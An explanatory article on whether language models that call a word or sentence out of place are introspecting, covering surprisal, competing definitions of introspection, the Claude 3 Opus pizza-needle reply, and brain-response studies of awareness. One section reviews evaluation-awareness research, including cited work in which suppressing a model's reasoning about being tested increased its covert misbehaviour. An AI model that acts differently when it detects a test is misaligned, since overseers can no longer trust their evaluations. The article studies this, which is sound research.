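# Whether a language model that notices an unexpected word is doing more than statistical prediction

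## What a next-word predictor computes, and what is in dispute

A language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on models of this kind, and they sometimes react to a word that does not fit. A model may apologise for a word that somebody else placed in its answer, or remark that one sentence in a long document looks out of place. Researchers disagree about what produces these reactions. They may be ordinary next-word prediction, since comments about oddness often follow odd things in the text models learn from. Or the model may hold some record of what it had expected, compare the word with that record and report the mismatch. The remark alone cannot settle the question, because the model gives a low probability to any unexpected word under both explanations, and the dispute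 is about what it does in response.

### Tokens, surprisal and entropy

Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Cat" is usually one token, while a rare surname may take four. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. Ordinary software outside the network then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next position. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software draw unlikely tokens more often. At low temperature, it nearly always draws one of the most likely tokens.

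The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

S = −ln p

Surprisal calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A token with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.11 nats, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.001 has 6.9. Every tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3 nats. The name is easy to misread, and Katz (2026) notes in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* that a model is "surprised" only in the information-theoretic sense.

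Entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token: H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the vocabulary. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a model has written "You're absolutely" and gives "right" a probability of 0.9, "correct" 0.099 and "wrong" 0.001. The entropy is 0.33 nats, so if "wrong" comes next, its surprisal of 6.9 nats is about 21 times the expected value. If a thousand tokens are equally likely instead, each also has a surprisal of 6.9 nats, but the entropy is 6.9 nats too, so none of them is unusual. A low probability is therefore a poor measure of oddness by itself. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) uses the relative excess, (S − H)/H, where S is the token's surprisal. This is about 20 for "wrong" in the first case and 0 for every token in the second.

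The background level of uncertainty also varies widely with the kind of text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, Asvin G. and Lindsey measured a median entropy of 0.02 nats on the model's own chat answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. Part of that gap comes from the chat formatting, which the web text lacked. Even so, a foreign word would stand out more in the model's own answer, where the next word is usually almost certain, than on a web page, where many words are mildly surprising.

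### The training error stays outside the network

Pretraining also uses surprisal. In this long first phase of training, a network learns from a mass of existing text. A training program calculates the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token, then adjusts the network's weights so that this surprisal would have been slightly lower. The average surprisal over many tokens is the cross-entropy. Pretraining produces a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant, partly using other scores, such as people's preferences between two answers.

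The training program does all this arithmetic. The network never receives its error as an input, and in ordinary use the error isn't calculated at all. The software passes the network only the token it drew, not the token's probability, its rank in the list or the temperature of the draw. If a running model registers that a token was unexpected, it must do so using only the token and whatever it computed earlier.

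Lindsey (2026), who studied models made by his employer, Anthropic, points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that keeping track of how likely the recent tokens were helps to predict the next ones. One misspelling makes another more likely, and an odd turn of phrase may mean that a different speaker has taken over. So training a network to predict the next token is no reason to think it lacks an internal measure of surprise, and if anything is a reason to look for one.

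### How later positions read earlier ones

A network can compare a token with an earlier expectation only if it retains something of that expectation. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, do. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, describes the network as a program, one long function that runs once for each token. Its memory is a series of blocks, one per layer, and each block has a cell for every position in the text. At each layer in turn, the function writes to its own position's cell in that layer's block, then reads the cells of all positions up to and including its own.

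Engineers call the contents of the cells keys and values. A later position uses the keys to select which cells to read, then reads their values. During generation, the computer stores all the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again for each new token. These stored states are what the model retains of its past computation, apart from the words themselves.

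This arrangement limits how the model can compare a word with what it expected. A position can read from earlier positions only what they had computed by the same layer. Later layers therefore work with information that has been processed further, but have fewer layers left in which to use it. Because a prediction of the next token tends to take shape late, the position where "wrong" arrives can use a well-formed expectation of "right" only in its own late layers. Later tokens are limited in the same way, since a result that first appears in layer 70 of 80 is available to them only from layer 70 upwards. It can reach the early layers only if the model generates text that reflects it.

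*Latent Introspection* (2026) provides direct evidence that stored states can carry information that is missing from the text and that later tokens use. Experimenters added a vector to a model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes each token) during only the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The probability of "yes" rose from about 0.8% to about 39.9%, although the wording of the conversation was fixed. An artificial vector is different from a failed prediction, but the result shows that a model's answer can depend on information carried this way.

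### Two routes to the judgement that a word is odd

Suppose Claude has begun an answer with "You're absolutely" and "right" is by far the most likely next word. Someone with access to the model's turn inserts "wrong" instead (developers call inserted text a prefill) and lets the model continue. The model may well continue smoothly, for instance with "to question yourself", which restores the friendly tone. Any fluent predictor would do the same, so this doesn't show whether the model is doing more than prediction. If the model instead stops and says that "wrong" was not the word it meant, it could have produced that response in two ways.

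On the text-only route, the model judges the word by rereading the text. A model that has read millions of conversations has learned that assistants rarely open by telling a user that he is absolutely wrong. Longer insertions are easy to detect this way, since a run of misspelt abuse after a polite opening is an obvious sign of a second writer. One correctly spelt word in mid-sentence provides much less evidence. The method would work just as well if two humans had written the text, and any other capable reader, including a different model, could use it from a printout.

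On the stored-expectation route, the model compares "wrong" with what it had computed at "absolutely", before "wrong" appeared. A reader who has only the printed text has no record of that computation. But the model's stored keys and values preserve only part of it, and they don't record which word was sampled. If a thousand continuations were equally likely, the model had no definite expectation for the inserted word to violate.

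Lindsey draws the same contrast between recomputing from the raw input what the model would have said and consulting its earlier "intentions". He treats these as ends of a spectrum because attention can reach any stage of processing in between. His experiment with the inserted word "bread" changed the model's earlier states without changing the text. Other proposed tests shift the text or have it read afresh.

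### A limit on every detector

What follows in this sub-section is a derivation from the architecture, with invented numbers, and not a finding from the literature.

For fixed weights, a network's activations depend only on the tokens it has read. As nostalgebraist points out, a transformer performs the same computation whether it writes the tokens one at a time or reads them all at once in a finished text. If a model samples "wrong" after "You're absolutely", as it will about once in a thousand tries, it therefore ends up in the same state as if a person had inserted the word there, apart from rounding differences in the hardware.

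No detector inside the network can separate these conversations, however much of the state it has access to. The stored expectation is no help either, since it favoured "right" in both. An insertion can only be inferred from improbability, and the inference follows Bayes' rule. Say that one token in a hundred at such positions is an insertion, that an inserter would choose "wrong" with probability 0.05, and that the model would draw it with probability 0.001. Then

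P(inserted, given "wrong") = (0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.34.

A model that flagged every such word as foreign would be wrong about two times in three. The estimate depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, here 50 to 1. If the model were as likely as the inserter to write "wrong", the word would leave the estimate at 0.01. If two inserted tokens in a row each have a ratio of 50, the estimate rises to 0.96, which is why long insertions are much easier to catch than single words. The prior matters as much. If an experimenter tells the model that someone has tampered with half of all such positions, a single "wrong" raises the estimate to 0.98. Mentioning tampering in the question therefore changes the reasonable answer without changing the model's sensitivity.

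Whether a model produced a word is also a separate question from whether it had predicted that word. If a model samples an unlikely word and then outputs "I did not mean to say that," the statement is false if it means that someone else supplied the word, but it may be accurate about what the model had computed beforehand.

The argument assumes that the context is the same and that nobody has altered the activations directly. If a model normally writes out hidden reasoning before it answers, an answer without that reasoning gives the network extra information, so the first condition fails. Experimenters break the second condition on purpose when they inject a pattern into the network. They hold the text constant, so a difference in the answers must come from the altered activations.

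### Five claims that people run together

When someone says that a model "noticed" a word, the statement may contain any of the following claims.

1. The word was improbable. Anyone who can see the output probabilities can check this.
2. The network carries a signal of the improbability. Some pattern in its activations, at the word or after it, varies with the word's surprisal.
3. The model can report it. Asked whether anything was odd, it gives answers that depend on whether something was.
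4. The report uses the model's own earlier states, and does not rest on a rereading of the text alone.
5. The model represents those states as its own. Something in the computation stands for "what I was going to say", over and above a mismatch between two patterns.

A language model's activations can carry information that the model fails to report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a model nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them, and asked which sentence had changed. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer off the activations. In OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose training stages are public, the probe was right 98.3% of the time after 8.4 billion tokens of training, while the model's own answers were at the chance level of 11.1%. In the finished base model, the figures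 were 99.1% and 89.6%. With random weights, before any training, the probe reached 37.2%. These perturbations were artificial and four times the size of a typical activation, so the figures do not carry over to surprise at a word. They do show that a probe can find a signal even when the model has had little or no training. The probe's success does not establish that the model uses that signal or can report it.

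"Can report it" also needs to be split into detection (saying that something is odd) and identification (saying what is odd). In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected concepts into two large open models, which often detected that something was there but could not name it. About three quarters of one model's wrong guesses were "apple". When the odd word is in visible text, naming it is trivial, so it would be more telling if the model named the expectation that the word broke.

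A system can correctly report an internal state without representing that state as its own. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold. The rule would detect interventions reliably, and the state would directly cause the report, but the rule would represent nothing about itself. The same would be true of a rule that printed "I did not mean that" whenever a token's surprisal passed 6 nats.

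People who say a model is "just pattern matching" may be denying different items on this list. If they mean only how developers trained the model, or what the network outputs, they deny none of them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the step from "its operations are next-token predictions" to "it cannot have such-and-such a capacity". That step needs separate evidence that a system of that description cannot implement the capacity. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that anyone who insists on the hard-nosed description could go further and call the model a number cruncher. It also distinguishes "next-token predictor" from "stochastic parrot", which implies that the system is insensitive to meaning.

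Other speakers mean that the model imitates the remarks people make in such places, and so they deny that its remark is a report at all. Others mean that the model reads the text as anyone might. They can accept that it carries a signal and reports it, but they deny that it uses its own earlier states. Someone could also accept that it uses those states and object only that comparing two patterns doesn't amount to representing a self. *Deflating Deflationism*, a 2025 paper on whether models have mental states, argues that general debunking arguments tend to beg the question and don't defeat modest claims that models have mental states. If that is right, it removes an objection in principle, but evidence for any item on the list has to come from experiments on particular models.

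None of the five is a claim about felt experience. Most researchers in this field are willing to accept that a network could satisfy all of them without feeling anything. Lindsey explicitly leaves subjective experience aside.

### What counts as introspection

Much of the literature discusses these questions as questions about introspection, but researchers define the word differently. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) of Google DeepMind give the most permissive of the main definitions. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. They defend this "lightweight" definition on the grounds that some respectable theories of human introspection require no more. On those theories, people learn about their own minds much as they learn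 about other people's, by interpreting behaviour.

When Google's Gemini was asked to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it stated among other things that it had read the poem aloud several times. This mimics human writers and does not meet the definition of introspection. In another test, Gemini was asked to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At low temperature it wrote a plain fact and answered "low". At high temperature it wrote about stampeding hordes and "quivering scents" and answered "high". The paper counts this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer, but it does not claim that the model is reliable at this.

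In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that the lightweight definition of introspection is too broad. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes. If he then correctly says he has a fever, he meets the definition, but nobody would call this introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues instead require privileged access, meaning that the process must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. Their practical reason is that a self-report an outside evaluator could match adds nothing to what the evaluator already provides.

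They also repeated the temperature test on four models from OpenAI and Google. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a "factual" sentence. A model also judged its own temperature no better than other models judged it from the same sentence. This last result is a little surprising, because a model could in principle have an advantage in judging its own temperature. Temperature affects how far the surprisal of the drawn tokens departs from the entropy, and the stored states of the model that wrote the sentence are relevant to both. The models evidently made no effective use of those states.

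"Privileged" access cannot mean exclusive access, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the same text and obtain the same states. Song and colleagues address this by comparing the computation required, since reading a stored state takes less than recomputing it from the whole context. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, instead limit the outside observer to the input and output text. They give the example of hunger, which other people must infer from a person's face or words but the person need not. Whether models have privileged access in either sense is unsettled, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes the results so far as mixed.

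Lindsey's definition is the most detailed, with four requirements:

- **Accuracy.** The description of the internal state must be true.
- **Grounding.** It must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because developers trained it to say so is accurate but ungrounded.
- **Internality.** The influence must not pass through the model's own written output. This excludes the temperature case.
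- **Metacognitive representation.** The report must derive from an internal representation of the state, and not be a direct translation of the state into words. If an experimenter stimulates a network so that it tends to say "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it has shown no recognition of anything.

Lindsey concedes that he does not demonstrate the last of these directly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, also from 2026, adopts all four criteria. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, require only accuracy (they say "faithfulness") and grounding, and their experiment shows why a model's competence doesn't establish that its self-reports are accurate. They trained a model to choose on behalf of fictitious characters with hidden preferences. Early in training, its choices correlated with those preferences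 at 0.82, but its descriptions of how it chose correlated with its actual choices at only about 0.25. After further training on the choices alone, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

Singh and colleagues, at New York University, require more for introspection than Song and colleagues do. They consider privileged access necessary but insufficient, because everything a network does is a computation over hidden states, including tasks that nobody would call introspective. They compare the further requirement to reflection in programming languages: an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) require less in *Me, Myself, and π*. By their definition, a model shows "policy introspection" if it can accurately compute some property of its own output behaviour without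 first writing the behaviour out. They reserve "mechanistic introspection" for properties that involve the model's parameters or activations.

If the model that disowns "wrong" reached its verdict by rereading, Song and colleagues' definition would exclude it, provided that another model does as well with the same text. Even the lightweight definition might not cover it, because an inserted word carries no trace of what the model had expected, whereas a reader can infer the temperature from the sentence. Naphade and colleagues could count the verdict whether the model reread the text or consulted its stored expectation, since a word's improbability is a property of the model's output behaviour. If the model consulted its stored expectation, the report would be grounded and internal in Lindsey's sense, and privileged if no outsider could do as well with as little computation. Singh and colleagues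 would still ask whether anything in the network represented the expectation as the model's own, or whether a mismatch had merely passed a threshold.

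## The pizza sentence that Claude 3 Opus called out of place, 2024

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, its most capable model at the time, and published one of the model's replies to a routine retrieval test. Opus answered a question about pizza toppings, then added that the sentence containing the answer might be a joke or a test. This was one widely discussed early case of a model calling something out of place, though it involved a sentence in a document, not a word inserted into the model's own answer. Some readers saw the remark as a sign of self-awareness, and others as an imitation of what people say in such situations.

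### How the test worked

A needle-in-a-haystack test measures whether a model can find one fact in a very long text. The tester hides a sentence (the needle) in unrelated writing (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. In November 2023 Gregory Kamradt ran such a test on an older model, Claude 2.1. According to Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, the haystack was a collection of essays by Paul Graham, who writes about startups, and the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in a San Francisco park.

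*The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic's technical report on the new models, describes a broader version of the test. For each prompt, the testers drew one of 30 needle-and-question pairs. They hid the needle in Graham's essays or in a mixture of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. They also varied the needle's position and the amount of text, up to 200,000 tokens (about 500 pages). Opus found the needle 99.4% of the time on average, and 98.3% of the time at 200,000 tokens.

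The needle in the published example was a claim that figs, prosciutto and goat cheese are the most delicious pizza topping combination, attributed to an "International Pizza Connoisseurs Association". Opus quoted the sentence, then wrote that it seemed "very out of place" among documents about programming languages, startups and finding work you love. It wrote that it suspected someone had inserted the sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention", and that the documents contained nothing else about pizza toppings.

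The testers had also ended the prompt with a line introducing the most relevant sentence in the documents, because this made the models less likely to refuse to answer. The published reply begins with that line, so the testers probably supplied its first words. Opus did not comment on them, which is unsurprising because they fitted the task.

### Albert's claim and the sceptics

Alex Albert, a prompt engineer at Anthropic, described the exchange in a post on the social network X, which VentureBeat reproduced in full. He wrote that he had never seen a language model do this before, and he called it "meta-awareness". He also concluded that the industry needed more realistic tests. His account went further than Opus's reply. Opus had written that the sentence "may" have been a joke or a test, and had not mentioned Anthropic or the testing of AI systems. Albert wrote that it had recognised that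 this "had to be an artificial test constructed by us".

Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, called the episode "fairly terrifying", Shibu reports in *An OpenAI Rival Developed a Model That Appears to Have 'Metacognition'*. She worried that a system able to tell when a person is manipulating it could go on to decide whether to obey, as Marques also reports in *Artificial intelligence Claude 3 recognizes that it is being tested*. Her worry requires only that the model can detect the manipulation and that its behaviour changes as a result, not that it is aware of anything.

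Jim Fan, a senior research scientist at Nvidia, thought people were reading too much into the reply. According to Marques, he argued that apparent self-awareness is pattern-matching to data that humans wrote to align the model. The contractors who write and rank example answers are in effect playing an AI, and they favour answers they find acceptable or interesting. Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute told Live Science, in *Claude 3 Opus has stunned AI researchers with its intellect and 'self-awareness'*, that asking whether something is a test is "exactly the kind of thing a person would say", and therefore what a model trained on human writing would produce. He thought it neat that the remark came in the right context, but saw no evidence of self-awareness in it. VentureBeat suggested that Opus could have read about needle-in-a-haystack tests during training and matched the prompt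 to them.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If Fan is right, the remark should depend heavily on post-training, whereas on Russell's account ordinary pretraining could be enough. VentureBeat's suggestion is hard to reconcile with the dates, because Anthropic collected the public web data for Claude 3 up to August 2023, three months before Kamradt's test. But the company also used data from contractors and data it generated itself, and gave no cutoff for either. In its post on Claude 2.1, it said it was constantly training Claude to be better calibrated "on tasks like this". Similar tests were also public before the cutoff. *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (Anthropic, May 2023) describes how the company changed one line of *The Great Gatsby* to make Mr. Carraway a software engineer and asked the model to spot the difference.

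Nadeau looks back on the case in *AI pulls back the curtain*. He agrees that models learned such remarks from people, but denies that they are repeating memorised text, because they make the remarks about inputs that cannot have been in the training data. He also suspects that companies do not train assistants to make these remarks, partly because the companies sound surprised by them in their own reports. The sentence in Anthropic's post does not settle whether they do. His argument against memorisation is stronger, but it is compatible with Russell's point, because a model can learn from human writing when people suspect a trick and then apply that to a new document.

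### Three conclusions in one remark

Opus's remark combined three conclusions that each require something different from the model: the sentence did not fit, someone had put it there, and the purpose may have been to test the reader.

To conclude that the sentence did not fit, a reader has to compare its subject with those of the surrounding documents. The text contains everything needed for that comparison, and Opus gave its reasons. High surprisal may have played no part. The start of the sentence was presumably improbable when the network first processed it, because the surrounding text was about something else. But Opus made its remark only after the user had asked about pizza and after it had copied the sentence out. A model that is copying usually gives each next word a high probability, so the words were no longer unexpected by then. The transcript doesn't show whether the network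 retained a trace of its earlier failed prediction or compared the subjects afresh.

A stray sentence may have been inserted deliberately, but writers also digress and make jokes, and software that collects web pages picks up advertisements. Opus had more evidence than the change of subject. The grand-sounding association makes the sentence look invented, and the user had asked about the one thing that the documents mentioned nowhere else. The same person writing the question and planting the sentence would explain that coincidence. A stranger who read the whole prompt on paper could reason the same way, using general knowledge of how people put documents together.

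Suggesting that the sentence was a test requires some knowledge of why people plant things. Teachers set trick questions, and survey designers include items that only an attentive respondent will answer correctly. Text about such practices is common enough that a model could suggest a test without having read about needle-in-a-haystack tests. The word "I" in "if I was paying attention" adds little, because it can stand for whoever has the job of reading, and a human proofreader might have written the same clause. Nadeau describes later cases in which models, unlike Opus in the pizza reply, use facts about themselves to infer that somebody is testing how they will behave in the real world.

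Opus could therefore have produced the whole remark by reading the text alone and drawing on ordinary training data. It may also have used a stored expectation, but the reply provides no evidence that it did. The reply also provides no evidence either way on whether the model represents its earlier states as its own, because Opus was never going to say the odd sentence itself.

### The missing controls

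Every needle in Anthropic's test was an inserted sentence, so a model that called every sentence it retrieved an insertion would have been right every time. A correct remark therefore does not establish that the model can tell inserted sentences from original ones. Establishing that would require measuring its false positive rate, which is how often it makes the same remark about an original sentence.

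Repeated runs would also show how common the behaviour was. Anthropic wrote that Opus made such remarks "in certain instances" and gave no count. Suppose that Opus made one in every 200 replies on average, regardless of the needle. A test with 2,000 replies would then produce about ten remarks, and someone choosing an example to publish would naturally pick one where the needle was as silly as the pizza sentence. The published transcript would look the same as if Opus had responded to the needle's oddity.

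To rule this out, an experimenter could vary how odd the needle is. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024), a study of retrieval, used the San Francisco sentence and one about a company called PistachioAI that received a patent before its Series A, an early round of investment. The PistachioAI sentence would hardly stand out in essays about startups. If Opus remarked often on pizza, less often on PistachioAI and almost never on Graham's own sentences, the remark would depend on the mismatch and not just on the format of the test. The experimenter could also move the pizza sentence to the mixed haystack, where a Wikipedia article on food might make it less conspicuous.

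Anthropic had already made a rough comparison of this kind with Claude 2.1. When asked about San Francisco, the model often replied that the essays gave no definite answer, and it scored only 27%. Anthropic then asked about something Graham had written himself, that he took a snapshot of his company's website a few hours before the announcement that Yahoo was acquiring the company. Claude 2.1 answered correctly wherever the essay appeared in the text. Anthropic concluded that the model was reluctant to rely on a sentence that seemed out of place. The comparison is better evidence of sensitivity to fit than the pizza reply because it includes a sentence that belonged. It is still imperfect, because Graham's sentence had a whole essay around it to support the answer and the model may have known the essay from training.

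When Anthropic started Claude 2.1's answer with a line announcing the most relevant sentence, the score rose from 27% to 98%. The similar line in the Claude 3 test may help to explain the pizza reply. It committed Opus to presenting the pizza sentence as the most relevant one, so Opus could not begin by refusing. Claude 2.1 would have expressed a reservation by declining to answer, but Opus could express one only after the quotation, starting with "However". This conjecture would be easy to test by removing the line and counting how often Opus still calls the sentence out of place.

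The question also needs a control. The testers asked about pizza toppings, which directed Opus to the needle, so the reply does not show that the model had registered anything odd while reading. An unprompted remark about the needle in a summary of the documents would be stronger evidence, because a request for a summary does not point to it. Asking whether anything in the documents looks wrong would be less suitable, because the question suggests that something does.

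Giving a base model the same documents and the beginning of an assistant's reply would help decide between Fan and Russell. If it also questioned odd sentences more often than ordinary ones, the contractors who write and rank answers could not fully explain the behavior. If only the post-trained model did so, Fan's account would gain support, though post-training might also have brought out an ability that the base model had but rarely displayed. Even with all these controls, a text-only reader could produce the same pattern of remarks, because the needle and its surroundings remain available to it throughout.

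### Later studies of models recognising tests

Researchers now study whether models recognise tests, which they call evaluation awareness, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites the pizza reply as an early observation of it. Such remarks later became common. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Models do well above chance when asked directly. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, and its four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) concludes that the recognition detectable inside the network substantially exceeds what models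 put into words.

Evidence on Mitchell's worry is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open reasoning models in which the same kind of change had at most small effects on their answers.

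Some of the apparent recognition was sensitivity to format. Benchmark questions look different from ordinary chat, so a probe that separates the two may have learned only the layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varied format and context separately and found that standard probes largely tracked the benchmark's structure. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), probes trained on pairs of prompts that separate format from context do detect the context itself.

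## How brain research separated detecting an odd sound or word from being aware of it

The published pizza reply showed what Claude 3 Opus said but not how its network had reacted to the sentence. Doctors who treat unresponsive patients often have a recording of the brain's reaction to an odd sound, but the patient can't tell them anything about it. The doctors need to know whether the reaction means that the patient is aware of the sound, and neuroscientists have designed experiments to find out.

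### The mismatch negativity

When a listener hears a run of identical tones and then a different one, electrodes on the scalp pick up an extra negative voltage towards the front of the head, usually 100 to 250 milliseconds after the odd tone begins. Researchers call this the mismatch negativity (MMN) and calculate it by subtracting the response to the usual tone from the response to the odd one. It does not require attention. Hsu, Tu and colleagues (2023) report in *The mismatch negativity to abstract relationship of tone pairs is independent of attention* that this holds even when the odd feature is an abstract relation between two tones.

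The MMN also appears in some patients who show no sign of awareness. Patients in a vegetative state are awake at times, with their eyes open, but show no purposeful behaviour. Those in a minimally conscious state show some signs of awareness, such as steadily following a moving object with their eyes. *Narrative Review: Quantitative EEG in Disorders of Consciousness* lists widely differing rates from studies of these two groups, with an MMN in 5 of 27 patients in one study, 7 of 12 in another and 2 of 19 in a third. A person's brain can evidently signal that a sound is odd even when the person reports nothing, much as a network's activations can carry information that the model's answers leave out.

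However, an extra response to an odd tone need not come from a failed prediction. Neurons adapt to a repeated sound, responding less each time. A new sound excites fresh neurons and produces a larger response, even if nothing in the brain had predicted the old one. In *Disruption of hierarchical predictive coding during sleep*, Strauss, Sitt and colleagues (2015) separated adaptation from prediction by playing alternating vowels (aBaBa) and occasionally ending the sequence with a repeat (aBaBB). The second B breaks the alternation, but neurons that have just responded to B should respond to it less, or at least no more. Awake listeners still showed an extra response about 150 milliseconds after the last vowel began, which adaptation cannot explain.

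That response was undetectable during N2 sleep, a stage of non-REM sleep, although the sleepers' brains still reacted to a new vowel after four identical ones (aaaaB). Strauss and colleagues conclude that the sleeping brain still adapts to repeated sounds but no longer predicts upcoming ones. If the same is true of other unconscious states, a patient's reaction to an odd tone is weak evidence that the brain had predicted anything.

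### Five tones and two rules

Even an MMN that reflects a prediction cannot show that the listener noticed the tone. In 2009 Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues published the local-global test, which contrasts a short-range pattern with a rule that listeners can learn only over many seconds. *Event related potentials elicited by violations of auditory regularities in patients with impaired consciousness* (Faugeras, Rohaut and colleagues, 2012) describes the test in detail and reports its use on a larger group of patients.

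Listeners hear groups of five short sounds, with a pause of about a second and a half between groups. Each block opens with 20 to 30 repetitions of one group, which then makes up 80% of the block. A second group makes up the other 20%, and the experimenters ask the listeners to count those rare groups. There are four cases:

| Usual group in the block | Group the listener hears | Does the last tone differ from the four before it? | Does the group break the block's rule? |
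|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAA | AAAAA | No | No |
| AAAAA | AAAAB | Yes | Yes |
| AAAAB | AAAAB | Yes | No |
| AAAAB | AAAAA | No | Yes |

In a block where most groups of tones follow the pattern AAAAB, the final B differs from the tones before it but follows the block's rule. A rare AAAAA group breaks that rule, even though its tones are all the same. Because each group is common in one kind of block and rare in another, a difference between brain responses to common and rare groups across the blocks cannot come from the sounds themselves.

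Some arithmetic that is not in the papers shows how the violations relate to surprisal. In a block of AAAAB groups, after the opening repetitions, an A within a group is followed by another A 80% of the time and by a B 20% of the time. A predictor that uses only the previous tone assigns the final B a surprisal of 1.61 nats and a final A 0.22 nats. A predictor that also tracks the position in the group and the rule of the block assigns the final B a probability of 0.8 and a final A 0.2, so the B now has a surprisal of 0.22 nats and the A 1.61. Both violations are improbable events, but a predictor needs more memory to assign a low probability to the final A than to the final B.

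In awake listeners, a break in the short-range pattern produced the MMN whether or not they attended to the sounds. A break in the block's rule produced the P3b, a later positive voltage towards the back of the head, roughly 300 to 700 milliseconds after the last tone began. All 11 of the 2009 volunteers who counted the rare groups had both responses, according to *Electrophysiological evidence of preserved hearing at the end of life*, a study of hospice patients. The late response disappeared when a visual task distracted the listeners. Among volunteers who had no instructions, it appeared only in those who could report that some groups had broken the rule. The 2009 experiment also included eight unresponsive patients. Three of the four in a minimally conscious state had the late response, and none of the four in a vegetative state did.

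Faugeras and colleagues obtained 65 usable recordings from 49 patients, some of whom they recorded more than once, and counted how many contained each response:

| Group | MMN | Late response to a broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Conscious patients | 8 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Minimally conscious patients | 9 of 28 | 4 of 28 |
| Vegetative patients | 6 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

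Both responses become less common as consciousness declines, but the late one drops off more. The two vegetative patients who had the late response showed behavioural signs of consciousness three and four days later, while only two of the 20 without it did so within a week. Faugeras and colleagues suggest that the two patients with the response were already conscious when tested, which would mean that no unconscious patient had it. This explanation uses the test to correct the diagnosis they were checking it against, though the quick recoveries give the explanation some independent support.

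The absence of the late response is much weaker evidence about whether a patient is conscious than its presence is. Only 11 of the 41 recordings from conscious or minimally conscious patients contained it, and a patient may be conscious without following the rule or the instruction to count. The signal is also faint. *Computational predictive processing models of consciousness*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which a program was tested on distinguishing usual groups from rare ones using the brain recordings. It scored 50.2% for vegetative patients, 51.7% for minimally conscious ones and 56.2% for conscious ones, where chance is 50%.

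The hospice researchers raised a problem with the original analysis, in which Bekinschtein's team pooled both kinds of rare group. One kind was AAAAB in a block of AAAAA, where the last tone both differs from the tones before it and breaks the rule. Some of the supposed response to the rule could therefore have been a response to the change of tone. The hospice researchers analysed the two kinds separately and still found a P3b to each in 88–94% of their healthy volunteers, so pooling doesn't account for the effect.

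### Whether the P3b marks awareness

Some of the best evidence in favour came from sleep. Strauss and colleagues asked people to press a button whenever they were aware of a rare group of sounds, then let them fall asleep. In N1, the lightest stage, people drift in and out of responding. The late response persisted while they were still pressing the button and vanished once they stopped. In deeper sleep, only an early, brief reaction remained, and only to groups they had already heard while awake.

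A study of coma patients produced a conflicting result. Tzovara, Simonin and colleagues (2015), in *Neural detection of complex sound sequences in the absence of consciousness*, tested 24 patients in the first two days after cardiac arrest, varying the length of the sounds instead of their pitch. Their program distinguished rare groups of sounds from usual ones above chance in 10 patients, five of whom were sedated, cooled to about 33 °C and impossible to rouse at the time. It did no better with healthy people, succeeding in 4 of 11 who performed a task on the sounds and 2 of 10 who only listened.

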